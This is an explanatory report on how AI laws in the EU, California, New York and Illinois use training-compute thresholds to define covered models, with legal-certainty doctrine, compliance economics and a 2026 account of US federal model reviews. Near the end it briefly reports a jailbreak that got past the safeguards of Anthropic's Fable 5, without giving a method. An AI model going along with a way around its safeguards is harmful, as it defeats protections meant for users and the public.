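# Legal certainty for AI developers: how regulators can make clear in advance which models are covered

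## The laws that cover only some AI models, and where they draw the line

Since 2024, the European Union and three US states have enacted laws that place special duties on the developers of only some AI models. A model is covered by a law if its developer has duties under that law. California, New York and Illinois aimed their laws at the few models that might contribute to mass casualties or more than a billion dollars of damage. The EU's law also covers ordinary general-purpose models, but places the heaviest duties on the developers of the most capable ones. All four laws classify models at least partly by the computing power used to train them.

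A large training run ties up thousands of chips for weeks or months, so a developer wants to know before committing the money whether the law will cover the model. Legal certainty is the principle that people must be able to know from published law what is required of them and when. California's legislature instructed the California Department of Technology to review the definitions in its AI statute every year, with the first review due by January 1, 2027, and to consider how far a person can determine coverage "before beginning to train or deploy a foundation model".

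### Foundation models, FLOP and thresholds

A foundation model, such as the ones behind today's chatbots, is a general model that people can put to many uses. The three states share one definition, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the California statute, gives it in full. The developer must have trained the model on a broad data set and designed it for generality of output, and the model must be adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A model built only to forecast the weather would probably not qualify, however much computing power it took to build.

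Such a model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the outputs, and each adjustment takes a great deal of arithmetic. One step of that arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. The US statutes also count integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers), so changing the number format does not exclude operations from the total.

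FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOPS, operations per second, measures the speed of hardware. People who work on these laws mix the two up. For example, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a think tank's comparison of the state and EU rules, spells out the unit in the US bills as operations per second, which would turn a limit on training into a limit on chip speed.

The operation totals are so large that lawmakers write them as powers of ten. One chip sustaining 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 20,000 such chips would need about 58 days. A threshold of 10^25 is a tenth of a threshold of 10^26.

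A threshold is the value of a metric above which a law applies or regulators presume that it applies. Developers usually keep training a model after the main run, which uses more compute. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific data set, and reinforcement learning trains the model further by rewarding good outputs.

### Four questions inside one

Whether a law covers a model depends on what kind of model it is, whether it is large or capable enough, whether the company is the one responsible for it, and when the duties begin. A developer can be sure of three of these and still be unsure about the fourth.

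The states identify the kind of model covered by using the definition of a foundation model above, which has no numerical threshold. The EU AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model", roughly one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because that definition is hard to apply to a particular model, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) added an indicative figure. As a rule, a model counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. However, a model above that figure is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a model below it may be general-purpose if its abilities are unusually broad.

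The size threshold is much more rigid in the United States than in Europe. In all three states, a foundation model becomes a "frontier model" when its training compute exceeds 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Including later modifications raises problems when one company modifies another's model. The statutes contain no procedure for a developer to seek an exemption for a model above the threshold or for an official to extend coverage to a model below it.

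The EU AI Act uses a training compute threshold as a starting point. Article 51, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* from the consolidated text of July 2026, attaches the heaviest duties to models with "systemic risk". The test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP does. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) notes that a provider may rebut that presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

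The state laws also divide developers into two tiers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates include any business that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that shares a parent with it, so a small laboratory inside a big corporate group must count the whole group's revenue. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a model and must report serious safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarize their risk assessments. Revenue therefore matters only for developers of frontier models. A start-up with no sales has the lighter duties if it trains a model above 10^26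 operations, and a company with $50 billion in sales has no duties if none of its models exceed that threshold.

The AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, according to the scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It has no revenue test for models. A provider that releases a model under an open license, with its weights, is exempt from some documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk. New York's law, as published on the New York State Senate site, covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. It exempts accredited New York universities to the extent that they do academic research on AI models.

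The transparency report is due when the developer deploys the model, which means making it available to third parties for use, modification or copying. Giving it to an outside laboratory mainly for evaluation does not count. A developer can become a frontier developer much earlier. In California and New York, the term covers a person who has initiated training and "intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold, so a developer can qualify on the first day of a training run, before a frontier model exists.

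The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* leaves out the words about intention. It defines a frontier developer as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, and a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Someone three weeks into a long run has started training a model, but it is not clear that the model is a frontier model yet. Illinois probably means the same as its neighbors, but the difference could matter because both Illinois and New York forbid a large frontier developer even to develop a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement on file.

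### The enacted thresholds

The table shows where the laws draw the line, based on their text in early December 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

| Law | Line for the model | Line for the company | Duties run from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Above 10^23 FLOP: an indication, from the Commission's guidelines | Any provider placing the model on the EU market | August 2, 2025 |
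| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Above 10^25 FLOP: a presumption; designation possible below it | The same | August 2, 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | All frontier developers; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 | Above 10^26 operations | As in California | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 operations | As in California | January 1, 2027; risk framework and outside audits from January 1, 2028 |

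In Europe the duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026, according to AI Tech Connect. In Illinois the disclosure statement is due from the start of 2027, a year before large developers must have a published framework or hire an auditor.

The 10^26 figure predates all of the state laws. It first appeared in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which has since been revoked. No model on the market had crossed it at the time. Grok 3 was the first to cross it, in February 2025, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Congress has not enacted a threshold, but proposals are pending, including a bipartisan House draft that uses the same figure.

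### What changed in 2026

New York's entry in the table differs considerably from the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025. That version covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, had compute costs above $100 million. It also covered models derived from a frontier model by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. For those, the cost threshold was only $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Its duties applied to "large developers", companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such training.

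Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it. She objected in her memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). On March 27, 2026, she signed the amendment, which repealed the original article and adopted California's definitions almost word for word. The amendment removed both cost tests and the distillation clause.

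The amendment changed which companies the law covers, because a spending test and a revenue test pick out different ones. A start-up with few customers that spent $150 million of investors' money training one model above 10^26 was a large developer with the full set of duties under the original text. Under the amended text, it is an ordinary frontier developer with a lighter set. An established company with billions in sales that crosses 10^26 for $80 million was outside the original law but is now in its upper tier. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) had pointed out before the change that the two tests could cover different groups of companies. Developers planning ahead can now use one calculation for three states.

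The EU also amended its AI Act in 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on July 27. It postponed the main duties for "high-risk AI systems", products and services that use AI in areas such as employment or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. Those rules concern what a system is for. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the consolidated text still sets the presumption at 10^25 FLOP. The date for model providers did not change either, though headlines about delay may have given some developers the wrong impression. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) lists the main changes for businesses. The only one aimed at model providers extends the supervisory role of the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees them, to more of the systems built on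 their models.

### One training run under four laws

Suppose the developer from the opening had revenues of $300 million in 2026. In February 2027 it starts a main training run of 8 × 10^25 operations for a general-purpose chatbot, which it plans to sell in Europe and in all three states.

The developer can tell before training begins that the EU's presumption of systemic risk will apply unless the developer rebuts it, because the planned 8 × 10^25 operations are eight times the EU threshold of 10^25. In the United States, the main training run alone leaves the model below the threshold in all three states. If the developer then adds 2.5 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.05 × 10^26 and the model counts as a frontier model in all three.

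California and New York would treat the developer as a frontier developer from February if it had planned the extra training from the outset. If it decided on the extra training only in the summer, because the first version disappointed, it would become a frontier developer when it made that decision.

Revenue growth can also change the developer's duties. With revenue of $300 million, it has only the lighter state duties throughout 2027. If its 2027 revenue exceeds $500 million, it becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2028, even if it does no new training. It then needs a published risk framework in all three states and a disclosure statement in New York and Illinois. The Illinois audit requirement begins to apply 90 days later.

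## Why developers should be able to tell in advance

The developer in that example could work out its position under all four laws before it bought any computing time, because the laws set numbers it could compare with its own plans. Lawmakers could instead have covered "powerful" models and left a regulator or a court to decide, some time after release, which models those were. The argument against that approach is that people can follow only law they can know, some duties begin before release, and a training run is expensive and impossible to undo. These premises support a coverage test that developers can apply before training starts, but they leave open how precise the test should be.

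### What a developer needs to be certain of

Legal certainty does not depend on how much a law demands. A ban on training above 10^26 operations would be far stricter than anything the three states have enacted, yet every developer would know whether it applied to them. Hardly anyone could say whom a law covered if it applied to the makers of "advanced" models, even if it required only a one-page notice.

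The law can also change often and remain certain. A legislature can move a threshold every year, provided it publishes the new figure before developers have to act on it. Leaving a text unchanged can make it uncertain if related law changes. In 1974 the European Commission adopted a regulation that placed certain goods under one subheading of the common customs tariff. A new classification with significantly different subheadings took effect in 1988, but the Commission never amended its regulation to match. The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in Case C-143/93 that customs officials could not apply the old regulation to imports after January 1, 1988, because traders could no longer determine its precise scope.

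A developer can know that a law applies to it without knowing how to comply. For example, a large frontier developer in California may be sure that it must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk but not know how much detail will satisfy the state. Legislators can specify exactly who has duties even if they describe those duties in general terms. Uncertainty about the duties is easier for developers to handle than uncertainty about coverage, because a developer that knows it is covered can hire staff, look at what its competitors publish and improve its framework over time, while one that doesn't know cannot tell whether to start this work.

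The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that a law aimed at one category of product needs a way to tell which products belong to it. Otherwise, the paper explains, some companies comply with rules that do not apply to them, others break rules they thought did not apply, and the public pays for the extra litigation and enforcement.

### Law that people can know

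The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the best-known account of the first premise in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He invented a king, Rex, who tries to make laws for his subjects and fails in eight ways, and he drew a requirement from each failure. Rules must be general, published, understandable, limited to future conduct, consistent with one another, possible to obey, reasonably stable and enforced as announced. Fuller argued that a ruler who fails completely at any one of these has not made law at all, because subjects have nothing to guide their conduct.

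Most of Fuller's eight principles of legality can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Fuller accepted that legislators must sometimes rely on ordinary notions such as fairness, and warned that a rule that only seems clear can do more harm than one that is openly vague. His account rules out a secret or retroactive test for which models are covered, but it does not require a numerical one.

European judges have turned part of this into enforceable law. *Legal Certainty in Tax and Customs Judgments of the Court of Justice* describes legal certainty as a general principle of EU law, common to the member states' constitutions, but finds inconsistencies in how the Court has drawn the principle's limits. In a classic statement of the principle, the European Court of Justice held in *Administration des douanes v Gondrand Frères* (1981), Case 169/80, a French customs dispute, that rules imposing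 charges must be clear and precise so that taxpayers can know their rights and obligations without ambiguity and "take steps accordingly". That last phrase is the important part for AI developers, because taking steps requires knowing the law in time to act on it.

The principle also limits where a new duty can come from. In *French Republic v Commission of the European Communities* (1993), the Commission had tried to go beyond an existing directive by adding obligations concerning companies above a specified turnover. The European Court of Justice held that everyone concerned must be able to foresee how EU legislation will apply, and that an act intended to have legal effects is void unless it states its legal basis.

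In the plainest case, security staff at Vienna airport stopped Gottfried Heinrich in September 2005 because he had tennis racquets in his cabin baggage, which they considered prohibited articles. He boarded anyway, and staff ordered him off the aircraft. A published regulation from 2002 banned "baseball clubs or similar instruments", but the European Commission had put its later, more detailed measures in an annex that it never published. The European Court of Justice's *A list of articles prohibited on board aeroplanes cannot be enforced* (2009), a press release on Case C-345/06, reports that the annex could not impose obligations on individuals, since people must first be able to learn of a measure through proper publication. Because the annex was secret, the Court would not say whether it dealt with prohibited articles.

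In the United States the corresponding idea is fair notice, which the Supreme Court derives from the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), a man convicted after a demonstration outside a high school challenged an ordinance against noise that disturbed classes. The Court said that a law must give people of ordinary intelligence a "reasonable opportunity to know what is prohibited". A vague law may trap innocent people and let police and judges decide cases as they please. The Court still upheld the ordinance, because its general wording was clear enough in the setting of a school.

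Businesses get less protection against vague laws. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a shop challenged an ordinance that required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Supreme Court upheld it, reasoning that economic regulation can be vaguer than other law because companies have to plan carefully anyway, can be expected to read the relevant legislation before acting, and can often ask officials what it means. The Court also tolerates more vagueness where the penalties are civil. A business can still win if an agency changes its position after the event. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Court set aside the Federal Communications Commission's findings that broadcasters had violated its indecency rules with fleeting expletives and brief nudity, because they had aired the material before the agency announced in 2004 that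 such moments could break the rules.

These cases set a minimum standard of clarity. A published threshold of 10^26 operations easily meets it, and US judges would probably accept a much vaguer rule for companies with legal advice as good as most AI developers have. But the looser test in *Hoffman Estates* assumes that a company can look up or ask whether a rule covers its model. That assumption fails if coverage is not determined until someone has examined the finished model.

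### Duties that start before release

Developers need to know before release whether they are covered, because several duties begin earlier. A company can be a frontier developer from the first day of a training run, and New York and Illinois require their disclosure statement before development. According to the California Department of Technology, California also collects periodic summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of frontier models. A company may use a model internally for months before it sells access.

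Article 52 of the EU's AI Act also requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will meet it. According to the Act's preamble, developers can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold, because they have to plan training and allocate computing power well ahead. President Biden's 2023 executive order similarly required reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" the models it covered.

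If a duty begins on the first day of training, the developer needs to be able to tell by that day whether it applies. Suppose a law imposed security duties from the start of training on any model that turned out to be able to help a novice build a biological weapon. A developer might discover when it tested the model in month five that it had been breaking the law since month one. Even if the law had been published years earlier, it would in effect have applied to this developer retroactively.

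Developers cannot reliably forecast abilities of that kind. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, also from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3. Early versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, then jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which can hide gradual improvement. Even if they are right, a developer would still struggle to predict when a model will meet an all-or-nothing legal test. Training compute is much easier to forecast, because it follows from choices the developer makes before the training run.

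The argument for telling developers in advance applies only to duties that begin early. The transparency report is due at release, so a test that works only on a finished model could still leave developers time to write it. A legislature could therefore use a numerical threshold for duties that begin with training and an evaluation for those that begin with release. California's legislature has treated an early answer as something to weigh against other aims, telling the Department of Technology to favor earlier and simpler determinations "if possible".

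### Money already spent

In 2024 it cost more than $100 million to train a model with over 10^26 operations, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. A developer that later regrets a training run cannot recover the computing time it used. Computing power gets cheaper every year, but developers have increased their use of it faster than its price has fallen. The computing power used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

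Suppose a training run costs $100 million, the model will bring in $115 million, and compliance will cost $20 million if the law covers it. A developer that knows the law applies will drop the project, which would lose $5 million. A developer that thinks there is a 50% chance the law applies will go ahead, because it expects to make $5 million on average. If the law does apply, the developer will still release the model, because the $100 million is already spent and a release brings in $95 million after compliance. It will then lose $5 million overall. Knowing in advance whether the law applies would raise the developer's expected profit by $2.5 million.

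Uncertainty can also stop projects that should go ahead. If the same model would bring in only $108 million, the uncertain developer expects to lose $2 million and abandons it. In half of these cases the law would not have applied, and the developer would have made $8 million.

Compliance is expensive in both examples. The state duties are mostly to publish documents and report incidents, and they will seldom determine whether a training run goes ahead in a project worth hundreds of millions. Irreversibility matters more when a law restricts release or imposes duties that a developer cannot perform late. A company can write a risk framework quickly, but late security measures cannot protect weights that have already been stolen.

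### Rules and standards

Even if developers need an early answer, lawmakers must still decide how exact to make the law. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the options by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers define a rule before anyone acts, whereas officials or judges define much of a standard afterwards, when they apply it to what someone has done.

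Biden's executive order had a main definition based on risk and a temporary one based on training compute. As *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts, the main definition covered models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to security or public health, which someone would have had to judge model by model. Until the Commerce Department wrote technical conditions, the temporary definition covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was primarily biological sequences. A laboratory could use its own records to check whether a model met the temporary definition.

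Rules usually cost more to create, because lawmakers must research the question before any case arises. Standards cost more later. Everyone who wants to act has to pay for a prediction of how an official will see the matter, and the official then has to work out what the standard means for that case. The number of cases determines which cost is larger, since lawmakers pay for the research behind a rule only once. The rule is cheaper overall when

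N × (a + e) > D

where N is the number of cases, a and e are the savings per case on legal advice and enforcement, and D is the extra cost of drafting the rule. If D is $2 million and the savings come to $200,000 a case, the rule pays for itself after ten cases. A speed limit passes that test many times over.

Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow the law when they can cheaply find out what it requires. Under a standard, some people will act without legal advice and guess wrong.

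If drafting costs were the only consideration, frontier models would seem poorly suited to a rule. Few companies train them, and the technology changes so fast that a carefully researched threshold may be out of date before ten developers have used it. The rule would be applied somewhat more times than there are frontier developers, because each new training run raises the question of coverage again and companies slightly below the threshold also need an answer, but that number is still tiny compared with the number of drivers on a road.

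Expensive mistakes favor a rule over a standard. Suppose a standard makes a developer 5 percentage points more likely to plan on the wrong answer, and a wrong answer costs $40 million in delay. The standard then costs an extra $2 million per run on average, and the rule in the example above pays for itself with the first run. High stakes also reduce the rule's advantage, because a company with $100 million at risk will buy good advice under either system. But a lawyer can only predict from existing law, and rare cases produce few precedents. Judges have decided so many traffic accident cases that a lawyer can usually say what reasonable care means for a driver, while a standard for frontier models might go years without a ruling.

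California's legislators considered a standard of this kind in SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The version the state senate passed in May covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model with enough training compute that it could reasonably be expected to match, on commonly used benchmarks, a model trained above that threshold in 2024. A developer would have had to compare a model it had not yet trained with a model above the threshold, and nobody released one that year. Lawmakers dropped the clause from the final version and added a condition that a covered model cost more than $100 million to train.

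Kaplow's analysis therefore favors a rule for coverage, mainly because mistakes are expensive and precedents would be scarce. Drafting costs matter less than one might expect, since a legislature can copy a number from another law at almost no cost. New York did much the same when it adopted California's definitions.

### Lines in the wrong place

Regulators can copy a compute threshold without doing new research, but that also makes it more likely to be wrong. Training compute is a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are a proxy for its risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that definitions with several layers of proxies are especially likely to drift from their purpose. Better training methods are one cause of this drift. According to research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, improved algorithms contribute as much as a doubling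 of compute every nine months. At that pace, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 6 × 10^24 in three years. A threshold of 10^26 would then miss that model but still cover a mediocre one trained inefficiently.

Part of this objection applies to simple rules rather than to rules set in advance. Kaplow distinguished when lawmakers settle a law's content from how detailed they make it. Drafters can add as many conditions to a rule as they like, as the executive order did with its lower figure for biological data. An official who applies a standard with little time or information will misclassify models too. Much of the misfit comes from using a single number for everything, and lawmakers could reduce it by adding detail. But each added condition makes it harder to work out in advance whether a model is covered.

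Regulators can also treat the threshold as a first filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and update it, an approach that *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* favors. They can then exempt models that the threshold wrongly includes, but they will still miss dangerous models below it, because nobody examines those. To cover those models, a law needs another mechanism, such as the Commission's power to designate them, which leaves developers just under the threshold less certain about whether the law will apply to them.

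### French companies with 49 employees

A threshold known in advance also gives people a reason to stay just below it. Some of the best-known evidence comes from France, where a company that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and take on several other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records from 1995 to 2007, concentrating on about 200,000 manufacturers. Far more firms reported 49 employees than 50. About 12% of firms with 49 employees stayed at exactly that size for a second year, compared with 4% of firms with 47 and 2% of firms with 52.

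To put a price on the duties, the economists modeled a firm's choice between staying at 49 employees without them and growing to a larger size n with them. A firm is indifferent between the two when

αf(49) − 49w = αf(n) − τwn − F

Here α is the manager's ability, f describes how output grows with the number of workers, w is the wage, τ is the factor by which the duties raise the cost of each worker, and F is a fixed cost. Managers slightly below the critical level of ability keep their firms at 49 workers, and those above it choose a noticeably larger size. The economists could therefore estimate the costs from the distribution of firm sizes, which has a bulge up to 49, a thin stretch ending at about 59, and fewer firms than expected at every larger size.

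The study found that the duties acted like a 2.3% tax on labor. Because French wages do not fall easily, the loss came to 3.4% of GDP, much of it through unemployment. If wages could fall freely, the loss would be 1.3%. Workers and large firms lost, while small firms gained because they could hire at lower wages without bearing the duties.

In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) doubted that all these firms were really so small. Employers report their own headcount on a tax return and face no tax penalty for a wrong figure. The researchers rebuilt each firm's headcount from payroll records, using the same definition, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that declared too few workers rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 workers became more likely to leave out exactly one, firms with 51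 to leave out two, and so on.

The false figures seem to have helped firms avoid works councils. The share of firms with a works council, or at least trying to elect one, jumped from around 25% to 60% once the declared headcount passed 49. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu concluded in a related paper, *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (2022), that the threshold may have had only limited effects on growth, and that its economic cost may be smaller than earlier studies had found.

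Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting and doubted that it explained much, given the threat of fines and prison. They also got similar cost estimates from payroll data, because their method relies more on the shortage of larger firms than on the spike. The 3.4% figure is open to serious doubt, but firms clearly responded to the threshold. The two teams disagree about how many firms changed their actual size and how many changed only the size they reported.

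AI developers might likewise try to keep a model, or the figure they report for it, below a threshold. The French evidence suggests that whether they do depends largely on who can check the number. Employers took more care with payroll records, where errors brought heavy fines, than with a headcount that no inspector relied on. It also matters how much the duties increase at the threshold. The French duties raised the cost of every worker, whereas most of the AI duties do not grow with the model, so a company that wants to train far above the threshold has less reason to stay below it.

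If a standard replaced the numerical threshold, companies would still prefer not to be covered by the law. Cautious companies would stay further below the boundary because they would not know exactly where it was.

### Developers with lawyers

The largest developers mostly don't need help telling in advance whether they are covered. They are some of the richest companies in the world and employ large legal departments, and the Supreme Court used similar reasoning when it relaxed the vagueness test for businesses in *Hoffman Estates*. A company that trains each new model well above 10^26 operations can assume that all four laws apply and set up one team to comply with them.

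Not every developer is in that position, because the laws also apply to start-ups with no sales. Companies that aren't covered also need to know this, if only so they can stop spending money on the question. Under a vague standard, even an excellent lawyer could only tell them how likely they are to be covered.

If a statute covers models with "dangerous capabilities", a wealthy developer can also dispute the meaning of that phrase with the regulator for years, at public expense, before anyone considers whether it complied. The developer has much less to dispute if the test is a number that outsiders can check.

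## What unclear boundaries cost

A developer that cannot tell whether a law covers it has to guess, and a wrong guess often harms other people. The doubt may arise because a statute is vague, because the developer fine-tuned another company's model, because official guidance came late, or because the government never published its test. The table sorts the resulting harms by who bears them and what kind of evidence supports them.

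| Cost | Who bears it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Needless compliance | Developers outside the law | Economic theory |
| Penalties for wrongly assuming an exemption | Developers inside the law | Economic theory |
| Delayed or withheld releases | Developers, and businesses that build on their models | Measured in days for two companies in 2026; losses reported only by affected businesses |
| Legal fees | Developers, their customers and taxpayers | Lawsuits on record, but without totals |
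| Arguments over scope before substance | Regulators and courts | One federal dispute in 2026 |
| Harm that the law should have prevented | The public | Economic theory |

### Too much compliance and too little

The standard argument, from Craswell and Calfee's *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (*Virginia Law Review*, 1984), is that doubt about a legal standard can make companies comply too little, since they might escape liability anyway, or too much, since extra caution improves their chances in court. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) puts this argument into equations.

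An invented example shows both effects. Complying with a law costs $300,000, the penalty for a violation is $1 million, and the regulator catches every violation. A developer that puts its chance of being covered at p expects to lose p × $1 million if it does nothing, so it complies when

p × $1,000,000 > $300,000, or p > 30%

A developer at 40% complies, although it is probably exempt. One at 20% does not, although the law may cover it.

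Suppose there are ten developers at each level and their estimates are accurate. All ten who see a 40% chance of being covered comply, and on average six of them waste $300,000 each. None of the ten who see a 20% chance comply, and on average two of them break the law and pay $2 million between them. The public also loses whatever protection those two should have provided. If every developer knew whether it was covered, the six covered developers would comply for a total of $1.8 million and the other fourteen would pay nothing.

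The regulator can't fix this by changing the penalty. A $3 million penalty lowers the cutoff to 10%, so all twenty developers comply, fourteen of them needlessly. A $600,000 penalty raises it to 50%, and nobody complies. Weaker enforcement works like a lower penalty. If the regulator catches only half of all violations, the original cutoff doubles to 60%.

High penalties make developers more likely to comply needlessly than to break the law by mistake. The bipartisan House draft would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). If compliance still cost $300,000, a developer that expected ten days of maximum fines would comply even if it saw only a 3% chance that the law covered it. This calculation assumes that companies care only about average outcomes, so a start-up that could not survive a large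 fine would be even more cautious.

Companies can also choose how far to go, for instance by training a smaller model than they had planned. Calfee and Craswell used the example of a railroad whose sparks might set fire to neighboring fields. Let x be the level of risky activity, B(x) the company's benefit, L(x) the harm to others and F(x) the chance that a court will set the legal limit below x. If a violator must pay for all the harm, the company's expected profit is

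B(x) − F(x)L(x)

The best level for society, x*, is the point where a little more activity adds as much harm as benefit. At that point, the company's gain from going slightly further is

[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*)

The first term is positive because the company may escape liability and so ignores part of the extra harm. The second term reduces the gain because going further also raises the chance that the company pays for all the harm. The company goes too far if the first term is larger and holds back too much if the second is.

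The amount of doubt can determine whether the company is too cautious or takes too much risk. Suppose harm grows with the square of x, and a court is equally likely to put the limit anywhere within 20% of x*. The second term is then two and a half times the first, and the company is too cautious. If the limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and twice x*, the second term is half the first, and the company takes too much risk. A developer slightly unsure how to count its training compute might therefore stay well below a threshold, while one with no idea what a law covers might ignore it.

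If violators pay only for the harm beyond the legal limit, the second term disappears and uncertainty leads only to too little compliance. The AI laws are closer to the first case, since developers have the same duties whether a model is barely or far above 10^26 operations.

### Federal review in 2026

The United States ran into most of these problems within a few months. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, a restricted release. According to CSIS, this prompted the White House to consider having the government review the most capable models before release.

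On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. He directed the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The same agencies would set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). Developers could voluntarily submit such models for government review up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

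Ten days later the Commerce Department acted under a different law. As Lau and colleagues recount, Amazon's chief executive had reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a narrow potential jailbreak did not justify cutting off access so broadly. On June 12 the department used export controls to order the company, with 90 minutes' notice, to block all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not identify foreign users in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

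The June 2 order described voluntary review before release, so a developer who had studied it closely could still have failed to foresee that the Commerce Department would force Anthropic to withdraw models already on the market. For about two weeks, companies could not tell whether the government was singling out Anthropic or had a new policy for the whole industry, as Lee (2026) notes in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. White House officials first told *WIRED* that the models could return only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts said such a guarantee might be impossible.

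On June 26, the department let about 100 vetted companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls completely on June 30, and both models were back in general use by July 1. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company did not keep its commitments.

Also on June 26, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad release on July 8, according to reporting cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

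Officials completed the voluntary review framework by August 1 but did not publish it. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that they planned to show the details only to participating companies. The framework was meant in part to let developers work out with the government whether a model under development was in scope. Companies outside the process could not read how to get an early answer.

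In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) describes their complaint that secrecy entrenched the largest laboratories. According to the news site Semafor, the White House had previewed the document to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Nvidia, a very large company that supports open models, did have staff at the August meetings.

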